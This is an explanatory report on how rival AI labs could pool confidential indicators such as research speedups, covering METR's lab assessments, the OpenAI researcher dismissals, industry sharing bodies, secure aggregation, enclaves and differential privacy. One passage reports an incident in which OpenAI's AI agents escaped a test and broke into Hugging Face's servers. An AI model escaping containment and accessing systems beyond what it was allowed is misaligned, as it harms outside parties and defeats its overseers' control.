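| METR at Anthropic | Non-public information | No veto | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Confidential information | May request a delay | Apollo may explain its conditions and limits |

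Even without a veto, a company can redact much of the evidence. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews for the assessment of research pace that METR published in November. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that rivals could have used the confidential details to speed up their own work. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

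Anthropic's reason is a good argument for pooling, since an average over several labs would reveal much less about how any one of them got faster. METR is now an assessor at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could ask both for the same figure. Each company would still have to agree to let METR combine the figures.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An intermediary learns a lot from talking with employees, but those conversations can put the employees at risk. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, the week before. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes the company's statement that an investigation found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI said the firings were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out, and gave no further details.

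The researchers give a different account, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI had asked METR to investigate an incident in which the company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and the researchers' letter says he carefully removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter also says the researchers feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

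The public record doesn't show who is right. In both accounts, an employee and the company disagreed about what the employee could tell an intermediary the company had invited. A contract for pooling figures should therefore name the people who may speak to the intermediary and the subjects they may cover, and protect them when they stay within those limits. OpenAI's November protocols include a part on employee discussions.

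### Sharing through an industry body

The labs also exchange some information through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share safety information. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* lists six participants (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and three kinds of information: flaws in models, such as ways around their safeguards; threats, such as attempts to steal a model; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The forum set up legal and technical safeguards to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law.

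Recipients may use what they learn only for listed purposes, such as detecting threats, improving safeguards and evaluating models. The forum reports that the first year led to concrete safety and security improvements at member companies, but it gives no examples in its brief. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among AI security needs.

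None of the three categories covers research speedups or the division of compute. Capabilities of concern include model autonomy, so a lab might share evidence that its models can do research alone, but that wouldn't measure how much faster its own research goes. Extending the agreement to such figures would also make the rule on permitted uses harder to enforce. A company that learns of a trick for bypassing safeguards can fix its own models and has little reason to use the trick for anything else, but a company that learns a rival has moved a third of its chips to pre-training can't ignore that when planning its own next model. An intermediary has to control who sees which figures, because nobody can police how a competitor uses what it already knows.

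### How airlines and nuclear operators do it

In 2007 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS), which pools operating data from rival airlines. Airlines supply flight-recorder data and the safety reports that pilots and other staff file voluntarily. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, holds and analyses the data with FAA funding. A board of FAA and industry representatives decides which studies to run. The FAA sees results with the airlines' names removed, and the rules bar it from using the data to punish anyone. Each airline can compare itself with the industry as a whole. More than 40 airlines take part, and together they fly nearly all US commercial flights.

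The programme has found hazards that no single airline could easily have seen. Analysts who pooled cockpit terrain warnings found clusters in Northern California, and the FAA revised procedures there. The programme's effect on the accident rate is harder to judge, because flying was already getting safer before 2007. A 2013 audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's own inspectors had only limited access to the results. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, investigators found 85 very close encounters between aeroplanes and helicopters around that airport in about three years of existing records. So an intermediary can collect data and still leave a danger in place if nobody has the duty to look for it.

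Nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every US nuclear operator belongs and pays dues. Teams that include staff from other companies inspect each plant about every two years and grade it from 1 to 5. The public doesn't see the grades, but INPO reveals them to the industry's assembled chief executives, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premium. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees argues that operators were willing to take part because another accident at any plant could have shut them all down.

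American reactors ran at less than 60% of their capacity around 1980 and at about 90% from the early 2000s, while serious operating problems became much rarer. INPO was not solely responsible, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules over the same period and changes in electricity markets rewarded plants that ran more. Peer pressure also had limits. INPO had spent years pressing the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to improve, with little success. In 1987 the commission shut the plant after learning that operators were sleeping on duty, and INPO's president then criticised the company's management directly to its board. The company's top executives left only after these interventions. Rees concludes that INPO's influence depended on having a regulator behind it.

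The aviation and nuclear cases are better models for sharing incidents than for sharing research speedups. Airlines compete on fares and routes and have largely agreed not to compete on safety. In 1979 most nuclear operators were regional monopolies that competed little for customers. AI labs compete directly on the pace of research. Their interests look more like the airlines' on how often AI systems misbehave in internal use, because one lab's disaster could bring regulation on all of them.

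### Goodwill, money and independence

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. The last point is hard to dispute, because no law obliges a lab to let METR in, whereas a bank can't remove its examiners. Ending an arrangement early has at least become more embarrassing, since the labs announced these arrangements publicly and METR or a journalist would notice. A company can leave a short pilot more easily, by not renewing it.

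Money seems a smaller problem. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, only free tokens (the units by which AI companies measure use of their models), and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) credits donors for its recent hiring. But METR could hardly do its work without the access to models that companies give it. As one reader commented on the pilot's summary, the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. An intermediary for pooled figures would be less exposed to pressure if all the labs paid fixed fees several years ahead, because none could then threaten to stop paying after an unwelcome result.

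An overseer is captured when it comes to see things the way the companies do. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who generally couldn't audit someone they had lived with or dated. METR held back some unflattering claims in the pilot, but it also publicly criticized Anthropic's staff survey in detail and said that the company had plausibly crossed its own warning threshold.

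A captured intermediary does more harm when the figure it reports depends on judgement. It can check the share of spending that goes to compute against invoices, so even one friendly to the lab would have little room to shade the result. A research speedup depends on choices about baselines and quality, and a small bias in each choice could add up to a large one. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that no settled methods exist for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, and she wants the evidence itself made public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four levels of assurance to show readers how thorough an audit was. The lowest rests on a time-limited audit, while the highest requires continuous checks that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive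 the auditor. A pooled figure could carry such a label, set by the least thoroughly checked lab in the pool.

### Courts and break-ins

The labs' contract can require the intermediary to warn them of a subpoena and give them time to fight it, but a judge may still order the intermediary to hand over the figures. After a 2006 plane crash in Lexington, Kentucky, lawyers for victims' families sought safety reports that the airline's pilots had filed voluntarily, and in 2008 a federal judge refused to treat the reports as privileged. When a campaign group used the Freedom of Information Act to seek INPO reports that the nuclear industry had given to its regulator, a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the regulator could keep them secret because the industry had supplied them voluntarily and didn't normally publish them. Prosecutors may also investigate if they suspect that pooling helps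 competitors coordinate, as the US Justice Department alleged of Agri Stats, a data firm that serves meat companies.

Attackers can also steal data held by an intermediary. METR (2026) disclosed in August that it had had two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key to public AI models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security.

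Each additional organisation that holds a lab's figures adds to the risk of a breach. If each holder, including the lab, has a 2% chance of a serious breach in a given year, sharing with one intermediary raises the total risk from 2% to about 4%, and sharing with four raises it to nearly 10%. An intermediary is also a more attractive target than any one lab, because a single break-in there would expose every participating lab's figures.

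Evaluators who work on a lab's premises and equipment can leave most of the material there and take away only the few figures the pool needs. The intermediary can go further by computing the average, deleting each lab's figure, and keeping only the hash of each lab's sealed file. A thief or a court would then get a string of characters that reveals nothing. The intermediary has to delete on a fixed schedule set in advance, because destroying records after a subpoena arrives is a crime. It still holds every lab's figure until the scheduled date.

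## Secure aggregation: totals computed from hidden figures

Secure aggregation lets labs compute a total without giving their figures to anyone. Each lab splits its number into random pieces and gives them to different parties. Each party adds up the pieces it holds, and the parties then combine their sums to get the exact total. Cryptographers worked out the theory in the 1980s as part of a wider field, secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their data.

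### Adding numbers nobody can see

Suppose three labs have measured research speedups of 1.4, 1.6 and 3.2 and want to average them using a method called additive secret sharing. They multiply the figures by 10 to get whole numbers, 14, 16 and 32, and do all their arithmetic modulo 100. This means they keep only the last two digits, so 138 becomes 38, and add 100 to anything negative.

1. Each lab splits its number into three shares that add up to it modulo 100. Lab A picks 57 and 81 at random, which make 38, so its last share has to be 76, because 38 + 76 = 114.
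2. Each lab keeps one share and sends one to each of the other labs over a private channel.
3. Each lab adds up the three shares it now holds and announces the result.
4. Anyone can add the three announcements to get the total.

| | Held by Lab A | Held by Lab B | Held by Lab C | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of Lab A's 14 | 57 | 81 | 76 | 14 |
| Shares of Lab B's 16 | 20 | 35 | 61 | 16 |
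| Shares of Lab C's 32 | 90 | 8 | 34 | 32 |
| Announced | 67 | 24 | 71 | 62 |

The speedups add up to 6.2, so the average is about 2.07. Lab B has seen one share of Lab A's figure, 81, but learns nothing from it because Lab A was equally likely to send 81 whatever its speedup was. Lab B can also combine its shares with the announcements, but it can work out only that the speedups of Labs A and C add up to 4.6, which it could have found by subtracting its own 1.6 from the total. It couldn't learn more even with unlimited computing power.

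The labs have to choose a modulus larger than any total they might reach. Otherwise, if the speedups were 4, 4 and 3.2, the total of 112 tenths could come out as 12 tenths, and the labs would announce an average of 0.4.

### Who could break it

If Labs A and C show each other everything they hold, they can reconstruct Lab B's 16. They could also get it by subtracting their own figures from the total, so secret sharing has not made Lab B worse off. In a pool of five labs that hold one another's shares, two colluding labs learn only the combined total of the other three, and all four of the others would have to collude to isolate one lab's figure.

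Labs might prefer the simpler arrangement of sending their shares to two outside bodies, such as an evaluator and a university. Those two bodies could expose every lab's figures by combining their shares, but the arrangement is still safer than a single intermediary. If each body has a 2% chance of a serious breach in a year and the breaches are independent, the chance that both happen is 0.04%. The breaches would not be independent if both bodies ran the same faulty software. The labs should also choose bodies in different countries, so that no single court can order both to hand over their shares.

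The labs must also follow the steps honestly. Lab C can wait until the others have announced 67 and 24, add its own 71, and learn before anyone else that the total is 62. If it would prefer a total of 50, it can announce 59 instead. The labs can prevent this with the hashes they would use to seal their records. Each lab publishes a hash of its announcement combined with a long random number before any lab reveals its own, so no lab can change its announcement after seeing the others.

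### When a lab drops out

If Lab C disconnects before announcing its 71, the others cannot compute the total. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov et al., 2017) addresses this problem for Google, which wanted to improve word suggestions on phone keyboards without reading what people typed. Phones can lose their connection at any moment, so the protocol has to work even when some drop out.

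In one design, each pair of participants agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one adds to its figure and the other subtracts. A server then adds up the masked figures. Suppose Labs A and B agree on 37, A and C on 52, and B and C on 29, and the lab earlier in the alphabet always adds.

- Lab A sends 14 + 37 + 52 = 103, or 3.
- Lab B sends 16 − 37 + 29 = 8.
- Lab C sends 32 − 52 − 29 = −49, or 51.

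The labs add each mask once and subtract it once, so the server adds 3, 8 and 51 and gets the correct total of 62. But if Lab C never sends its 51, the server gets 11 instead of 30, the true total for Labs A and B, because the masks they share with Lab C have not cancelled. Those masks add up to 81, and subtracting 81 from 11 modulo 100 gives 30.

So the server needs a way to recover a missing participant's masks even if more participants drop out. Bonawitz and colleagues use a scheme that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. It hides a secret at the point where a line crosses the vertical axis and gives each participant one point on the line, called a share. Any two shares determine the line and reveal the secret, while a single share is consistent with every possible secret. A higher threshold requires a curve that takes more points to determine. At the start, each participant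 distributes shares of the key to its masks, and if it drops out, the remaining participants give their shares to the server. *LightSecAgg* (2021) gives an example with three participants in which any two shares are enough, so the server can still compute the total if one participant drops out, and no participant can unmask another on its own.

The repair can expose a lab whose masked figure arrives late. Suppose the server decides that Lab C has dropped out and collects its masks, and then Lab C's 51 arrives. The server can add 81 to 51 and read off Lab C's 32. A dishonest server could do this on purpose by pretending that Lab C had dropped out. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each participant add another random number and distribute shares of that too. If Lab C's extra number is 70, it sends 21 instead of 51. For each participant, the server may ask the others to reveal either the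 masks or the extra number, and honest participants never reveal both. A server that wrongly collects Lab C's masks gets 2, and can learn nothing about the 32 from that without the 70.

This protection holds as long as fewer participants collude than the threshold for recovering a secret. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the work, sets the threshold according to how far people trust the server. The threshold is more than half of the participants if the server follows the rules but tries to learn individual participants' data. It rises to two-thirds if the server might misreport who has dropped out, and to four-fifths if it can also read some participants' memory. In a pool of five labs, a four-fifths threshold allows at most one dropout.

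Labs may not need most of this machinery. *FederBoost* (2020), a system for organisations that train a model together, assumes that large organisations won't drop out, which makes the protocol much simpler. Labs have reliable connections, so one that disappears has probably left deliberately, and the others can start again without it. This is safe only if the abandoned run never produced a total, because subtracting one total from the other would reveal the missing lab's figure. The other labs would know which lab had left, because each of them shares a mask with it. If they publish the list of participants with the result, no lab can withdraw silently, as labs could in METR's pilot.

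### Cheap and expensive statistics

Labs can compute anything built from sums with almost no extra work. A weighted average takes two sums. If the labs in the example have 2,000, 1,000 and 500 research staff, each multiplies its speedup by its headcount and enters both the product and the headcount. The totals are 6,000 and 3,500, so the average researcher's speedup is about 1.7, well below the simple average of 2.07, and no lab has revealed its headcount. A measure of spread also takes two sums, one of the figures and one of their squares, but it reveals more. With only three labs, each could use the two sums to solve for the other two figures.

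Comparing hidden figures is harder than adding them. Lab A's shares are 57, 81 and 76, and Lab B's are 20, 35 and 61. Each of Lab A's shares is larger than Lab B's matching share, yet Lab A's figure is smaller. Because comparing shares doesn't reveal which hidden number is greater, the parties have to work through the numbers digit by digit and exchange messages at each step. Abbe, Khandani and Lo (2011) warn in *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* that general methods for computing any function on hidden data can be too slow to be practical, while means, variances and covariances need only simple protocols.

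One lab's false report distorts a median less than an average, but computing a median requires comparisons. For five labs with one number each, the extra computing would take seconds. The bigger obstacle is that the labs' lawyers and security staff would have to approve a protocol that few of them could check by hand. The labs could also find a median through a series of counts, such as how many speedups exceed 2, then how many exceed 1.5, but everyone would see the result of each count.

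How hard a count is to compute depends on who compares the figures with the threshold. If everyone knows the threshold, each lab can check its own figure and enter 1 or 0, and the count is just another sum. In the example, the labs would enter 0, 0 and 1 for speedups above 2. The count is harder to compute when the threshold is hidden, as when the labs ask how many of them are above average by more than a set margin. It is also harder if the labs don't trust one another to answer consistently, since the protocol then has to make the comparison on the figures they have already entered.

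### Employers, hacked companies and banks

The best-documented use comes from Boston, where a council that the mayor set up in 2014 wanted to measure the gap between men's and women's pay from real payrolls. At first, no outside organisation would take the risk of holding the raw data. *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities* (Lapets, Jansen and colleagues, 2018) describes the system that Boston University built instead. Each employer enters its employees' total earnings by sex, ethnicity and job level on a web page, and the software adds a random number, called a mask, to each figure. The university adds up the masked figures. The council receives the masks, encrypted so that the university can't read them, and adds those up. Subtracting the council's total from the university's gives the total pay across all employers.

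The university and the council could together expose every employer's figures. Lapets and colleagues consider this a reasonable risk where both want the project to succeed. According to Brown's *Tackling the Wage Gap with Code*, the council's first public report covered 112,600 employees and found that women earned 77 cents for every dollar men earned. By 2017, the data came from 114 companies and covered 166,705 employees, about 16% of the area's workforce. In that round, white women earned 75 cents for every dollar paid to white men, Asian women 71, Black women 52 and Hispanic women 49.

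Later rounds also used the platform. Boston University's *The Boston Women's Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline* (2023) reported that the gap had narrowed by almost a third. Employers join voluntarily, so changes in which ones took part may explain some of the decline. The university has since extended the system to employers reporting under Massachusetts law, as its article *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts* describes.

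The same software also showed how hard it is to correct a mistake in data nobody can see. In March 2018, nine companies used a version of it to report their spending with minority-owned businesses. It could handle numbers up to about 4.3 billion, and one company's figure was larger, so the engineers converted all the hidden shares to a system with a higher limit mid-session. In doing so they learned that the figure was above 4.3 billion, which anyone could have inferred from the company's public earnings reports. Lapets and colleagues warn that recovering from an incorrect entry is often impossible. If a lab typed 32 instead of 3.2, the other labs would notice an absurd average but couldn't tell who had made the mistake, so every lab would have to enter its figure again.

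SCRAM, a platform MIT researchers built to pool data on cyberattacks, is a closer match for AI labs because it involved a few large companies with embarrassing figures. Leo de Castro, Andrew Lo and colleagues described it in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in 2020. It uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with numbers while they remain encrypted. The companies create a joint key, and each encrypts its own data with it. A server does the calculation, and all the companies must cooperate to decrypt the result.

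In a pilot, six companies pooled data on their adoption of 171 security measures, their financial losses from 49 incidents, and the failures behind each incident. The results showed which kinds of failure had cost the group most, without revealing which company had suffered them. AI labs could use the same design for incidents in which AI tried to subvert research work. A lab that learned which safeguards had failed elsewhere could then check its own.

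Lo had earlier proposed secure aggregation for banks in his paper with Abbe and Khandani. They point out that banks rely on trade secrets because they can patent few of their methods, and that regulators lacked basic data on large firms' risks before the 2008 crisis. To demonstrate the method, they added up the property loans of Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo for each quarter from June 1986 to December 2010. The three banks took no part, and the Federal Reserve had already published the loan figures, so the demonstration shows that the arithmetic works, but not whether banks would enter secret figures.

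### Secure enclaves

An enclave, a protected part of a processor, hides the figures with hardware instead. Each lab encrypts its actual figure and sends it to the enclave. The enclave decrypts the figures, runs a program the labs have agreed on, and releases only the result. Because the program works with the decrypted figures, it can find a median as easily as an average. The labs use a process called attestation to check that the enclave is running the program they approved. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works.

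1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check the signatures.
2. As the enclave starts, the chip computes a hash of each layer of software, from the firmware up to the program itself, and signs the list.
3. Each lab builds the same software from its public source code, computes the hashes, and compares them with the signed list. It also sends the enclave a random number, which has to appear in the signed report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
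4. If everything matches, the lab sends its figure through an encrypted channel that only this enclave can read.

The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key and destroys the key when the enclave shuts down. The cloud company that owns the computer can switch it off but is not supposed to be able to read what is inside the enclave. Trask and colleagues don't claim this removes the need for trust. The cloud company and the chip manufacturer could still break the protection together, and so could anyone who stole the manufacturer's keys.

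Two trials have tested enclaves with AI companies. In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran one with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now AISI). They wanted to show that a government body could test a company's model without seeing the model, and without the company seeing the test questions. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, 2024) reports that the trial used public substitutes for the secret material, with GPT-2, an old model, in place of Anthropic's and five rows of a biology dataset in place of the institute's questions. With everyone on a call, agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. The computer needed 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest reviewing and approving.

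The trial that Google DeepMind announced in August 2026 used real secrets. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that develops methods for auditing AI companies, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on questions that no model had seen. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that Google could not see the questions and the evaluators could not see the model.

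Google still had a lot of power, since it owned the model, ran the cloud service, and used its own services to sign and verify the attestation reports. Trask and colleagues name other gaps in their 2026 report. Gemini relies on proprietary code that Google did not rewrite for the trial, so AVERI could not inspect all of it. AVERI knew this when it accepted the setup. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, because the build uses private signing keys. Enclaves slow computing by less than 5%, and the main burden was again the time people spent on legal agreements and code review.

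A pool of research speedups would avoid several of these problems. The program could be a page of public code that contains no trade secrets and runs on an ordinary processor. The legal work would remain, and so would the question of who owns the computer. Google trains frontier models itself, and Amazon and Microsoft have invested in labs that do, so a pool hosted by any of the three would put every lab's figure on an interested party's computer.

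Ownership matters because enclaves have a long record of security flaws. Researchers have extracted secrets through side channels, such as how long an operation takes or which parts of memory it touches, and by deliberately causing errors in chips. *Attestable Audits* (2025) mentions a newer flaw, memory aliasing, in which two addresses lead to the same piece of memory. Manufacturers fix many such flaws with updates, and labs can refuse to use an enclave with outdated firmware. Physical access is harder to defend against. In 2025, university researchers attached equipment costing less than $1,000 to servers' memory and extracted the keys that sign attestation reports. Someone with such a key could make an unprotected computer look like a genuine enclave.

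Labs can reduce the risk by combining the two methods. Two outside bodies could each hold their shares in an enclave, using chips from different manufacturers and data centres that no lab controls. An attacker would then have to break into both enclaves.

No frontier lab appears to have used secure aggregation or an enclave to pool indicators such as research speedup or the division of compute. In the two trials, Anthropic and Google used enclaves to test models instead. Lack of technical skill is not the obstacle, since Google engineers designed the protocol for phones and a university team ran the Boston study through a web page.

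### What the cryptography leaves open

Secure aggregation adds up whatever the labs enter, true or false. Abbe and colleagues argue that privacy encourages honesty, because a bank whose figure stays hidden gains nothing by lying and could badly damage its reputation if caught. This argument is persuasive for secrets that only rivals could exploit, but less so for a research speedup, because a lab that fears regulation still gains by lowering the average.

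Cryptography can at least tie each lab to the figure it entered. A Pedersen commitment acts as a seal on a hidden number, and anyone can combine the seals on several numbers into a seal on their total. Each lab would publish one before the calculation, and outsiders could check that the announced total matches the sealed figures. An auditor could later ask one lab to open its seal and compare the figure with the lab's records, without learning anything about the other labs.

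The total can also reveal a lot, even when each lab's figure stays hidden. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (Kotevska, Jha and colleagues, 2026) points out that members of a pool can subtract their own entries from the total, and that a released total can reveal who took part. In the example, Lab C subtracts its own speedup of 3.2 from the total of 6.2 and learns that the other two labs average 1.5. If AI slows neither of them down, each has a speedup of at least 1, so neither can be above 2. Lab C has learned that it is far ahead of both rivals, even though the protocol worked as intended.

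## What a published result gives away, and how to blur it

An outsider with no figure of their own to subtract can do much the same with two published averages. Suppose four labs report research speedups of 1.4, 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0, and the pool publishes their mean, 1.7. Then a fifth lab joins and the mean rises to 2.0. Multiplying each mean by the number of labs gives totals of 6.8 and 10, so the new lab's speedup is exactly 3.2. Statisticians call this differencing. It works on any mean or total, however carefully the pool computed it, and it also works when a lab leaves.

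Real figures would drift between releases, so the outsider's estimate would be slightly off. If the first four labs had reached a mean of 1.8 by the second release, their total would be 7.2 and the newcomer's true speedup 2.8. The outsider would still guess 3.2, which is 14% too high, but would be right that the newcomer was far ahead.

A pool could leave newcomers out of the published mean until several have joined. Two wouldn't be enough, because each could subtract its own figure from their combined total to find the other's, and with so few frontier labs, a third might not join for years. Publishing nothing for a year after the membership changes would be more practical, because the old mean would then be much less useful for working out a single lab's figure.

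Breakdowns cause the same problem within a single release. Suppose Labs A, B and C have speedups of 1.4, 1.6 and 3.2, and the pool publishes totals for the two labs that design their own chips (A and B, 3.0), the two with open models (B and C, 4.8) and the two with the most staff (A and C, 4.6). Each lab appears in two of these totals, so adding them and halving the result gives the sum for all three labs, 6.2. Subtracting the 3.0 for A and B gives Lab C's 3.2.

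Withholding a sensitive number doesn't help if readers can calculate it from the rest. *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025), a guide for European statistical offices, gives the example of an industry with three branches. The office withholds one branch's production but publishes the other two, 47,600 and 8,002, along with the total of 56,600. Anyone can subtract to find that the missing branch produced 998. A lab that published every share of its compute except pre-training would make the same mistake, because the shares add up to 100%.

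### The p-percent rule

Statistical offices had this problem long before AI labs did, because many of their tables cover industries with only a few firms. Their simplest check is to require a minimum number of contributors, usually three, because if there were only two, each could subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's. A pool of five labs meets that minimum but may still be unsafe if one or two labs are much larger than the rest.

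Suppose five labs spend $30 billion, $12 billion, $1 billion, $0.6 billion and $0.4 billion a year on compute, and the pool publishes the total, $44 billion. The second-largest lab subtracts its own 12 and learns that the largest spends at most 32. The true figure is 30, so the estimate is within 7%. No other lab can get as close on its own, because no other lab has as much to subtract. The p-percent rule tests for this worst case. A total is unsafe if

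total − largest − second largest < p% of the largest

Here 44 − 30 − 12 leaves 2, which is less than 10% of 30, or 3, so the total fails at p = 10. It would pass at p = 5. Offices choose p based on how sensitive they think the figures are.

Leaving out the biggest spender doesn't make the total safe to publish. The other four labs spend 14 in total, and subtracting the two largest amounts, 12 and 1, leaves 1, which is less than 10% of 12. The pool would have to get the dominant lab's permission or publish something other than a total.

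Some offices use an older test, the dominance rule, which rejects a total if the largest firm accounts for more than, say, 90% of it. Hundepool and colleagues show how this can fail. If two firms contribute 50,000 and 49,000 to a total of 100,000, neither comes near 90%, but the second can subtract its own figure and learn that the first contributed at most 51,000, which is within 2% of the true value. Applying the rule to the two largest firms combined catches this case but also rejects some totals that are reasonably safe, so they recommend the p-percent rule.

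They also insist that the office keep p secret. Suppose the budgets are 30, 12, 2, 1 and 1. The total of 46 passes at p = 10, because the three small labs together spend 4 and the rule requires at least 3, a tenth of the largest budget. The second-largest lab can subtract its own 12 from the total and work out that the largest spends at most 34. If it also knows that the pool tests at p = 10, it knows that the small labs spend at least a tenth of the largest budget, which lowers the limit to about 30.9.

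Research speedups pass this test much more easily than compute budgets, because no lab's speedup is thirty times another's. The five speedups in the first example add up to 10, and subtracting the two largest leaves 4.8, while the rule at p = 10 requires only 0.32. Rivals can also assume that every speedup is at least 1 and subtract that too, but the total still passes easily if the pool tests only the part of each speedup above 1. The same five labs could therefore safely publish their mean speedup but not their mean compute budget. However, the rule applies to one total at a time, so a mean that passes can still reveal a newcomer's figure when readers compare it with last quarter's mean.

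### What rivals know already

The p-percent rule assumes that each rival knows only its own figure. If the labs that spend 12 and 1 share their figures, they can work out that the largest budget is at most 31, which is 3% above the true figure. A pool can allow for this by subtracting the three largest figures from the total instead of two, and the total then fails the rule by a wider margin. Hundepool and colleagues think a shared adviser is more likely than a conspiracy, such as a financial adviser who works for three of the four companies in a table. Frontier labs share investors and cloud providers, who may know several labs' spending without anyone breaking a promise.

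If the lab that spends 12 is publicly traded and its accounts show that figure, anyone can do the subtraction that only that lab could do before. Alphabet and Meta already publish accounts, although their capital spending covers much more than training AI models, and Anthropic has registered for a listing. Chan and colleagues point out that outsiders can already estimate a lab's compute from its spending, and they encourage third parties to do so. Similarly, if four of five labs announce their speedups, anyone can work out the fifth lab's from the pool's mean.

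No minimum number of contributors reliably stops outsiders from working out one contributor's figure from a total. Hundepool and colleagues imagine a total for 100 companies, 99 of which publish their accounts, so anyone can calculate the hundredth company's figure. They don't conclude that a statistical office should require at least 101 contributors, because an office usually can't tell how much outsiders know about each one. A pool of five labs is in a better position because its staff could list what is public about each member before every release and rerun the test as if every rival knew all of it.

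A lab that realises competitors can read its figure from a published table may refuse to answer next time, or answer falsely.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy removes the need to guess what rivals know. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) proposed adding random noise to a result so that one contributor's entry can change the odds of any outcome by at most a fixed factor. This limit holds even against a rival who knows every other entry and subtracts them from the published result.

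Let M be the procedure that turns the labs' figures into a published result. M is ε-differentially private (ε is the Greek letter epsilon) if, for any two sets of figures x and x′ that differ in one lab's entry, and for any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

A lab's entry can make any result at most e^epsilon times as likely as it would otherwise have been. That factor is 1.1 at an epsilon of 0.1, 2.7 at an epsilon of 1, and 55 at an epsilon of 4. If a rival thinks a lab's speedup is equally likely to be 1 or 5, a release at an epsilon of 1 can make the rival at most 73% sure which it is. At an epsilon of 4, the limit is 98%.

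The guarantee covers only what a lab's own entry adds. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a study that finds a link between smoking and heart disease. Readers can then make a better guess about a particular smoker's health, whether or not that smoker took part. Similarly, if a pool announced a mean speedup of 4, everyone would raise their guess for every lab, including labs that never joined.

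The standard way to provide the guarantee, the Laplace mechanism, has four steps.

1. The pool fixes a range for the figures and counts anything outside it as the nearest end.
2. It works out the sensitivity of the result, which is the most that one lab's entry could change it. A count of labs has a sensitivity of 1. A table that counts labs in several bands has a sensitivity of 2, because a lab that moves leaves one band and enters another.
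3. It divides the sensitivity by epsilon to get a scale, b.
4. It draws a random number from the Laplace distribution, a sharp peak centred on zero whose height falls by a factor of e for every distance b from the centre, and adds it to the result.

Changing one lab's entry shifts the true result by at most the sensitivity, which is ε times b. The height of the curve at any published value then changes by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires. Dwork and colleagues call b the standard deviation of the noise, but the standard deviation is √2 times b. This agrees with the University of Washington's *Lecture 26*, which gives a variance of 2/ε² for a count.

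### Too much noise for five labs

If the pool limits speedups to between 1 and 5, one of five labs can move the mean by up to 4/5, or 0.8. At an epsilon of 1, the noise has a scale of 0.8 and a standard deviation of about 1.1. If the true mean were 2.0, the published mean would be below 1 or above 3 in 29% of releases. Half of those would be below 1, wrongly suggesting that AI slows research down.

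| Epsilon | Standard deviation of the noise | 95% of releases fall within | A rival who starts at 50% can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.5 | ±9.6 | 56% |
| 1 | 1.1 | ±2.4 | 73% |
| 4 | 0.28 | ±0.6 | 98% |
| 10 | 0.11 | ±0.24 | Over 99.99% |

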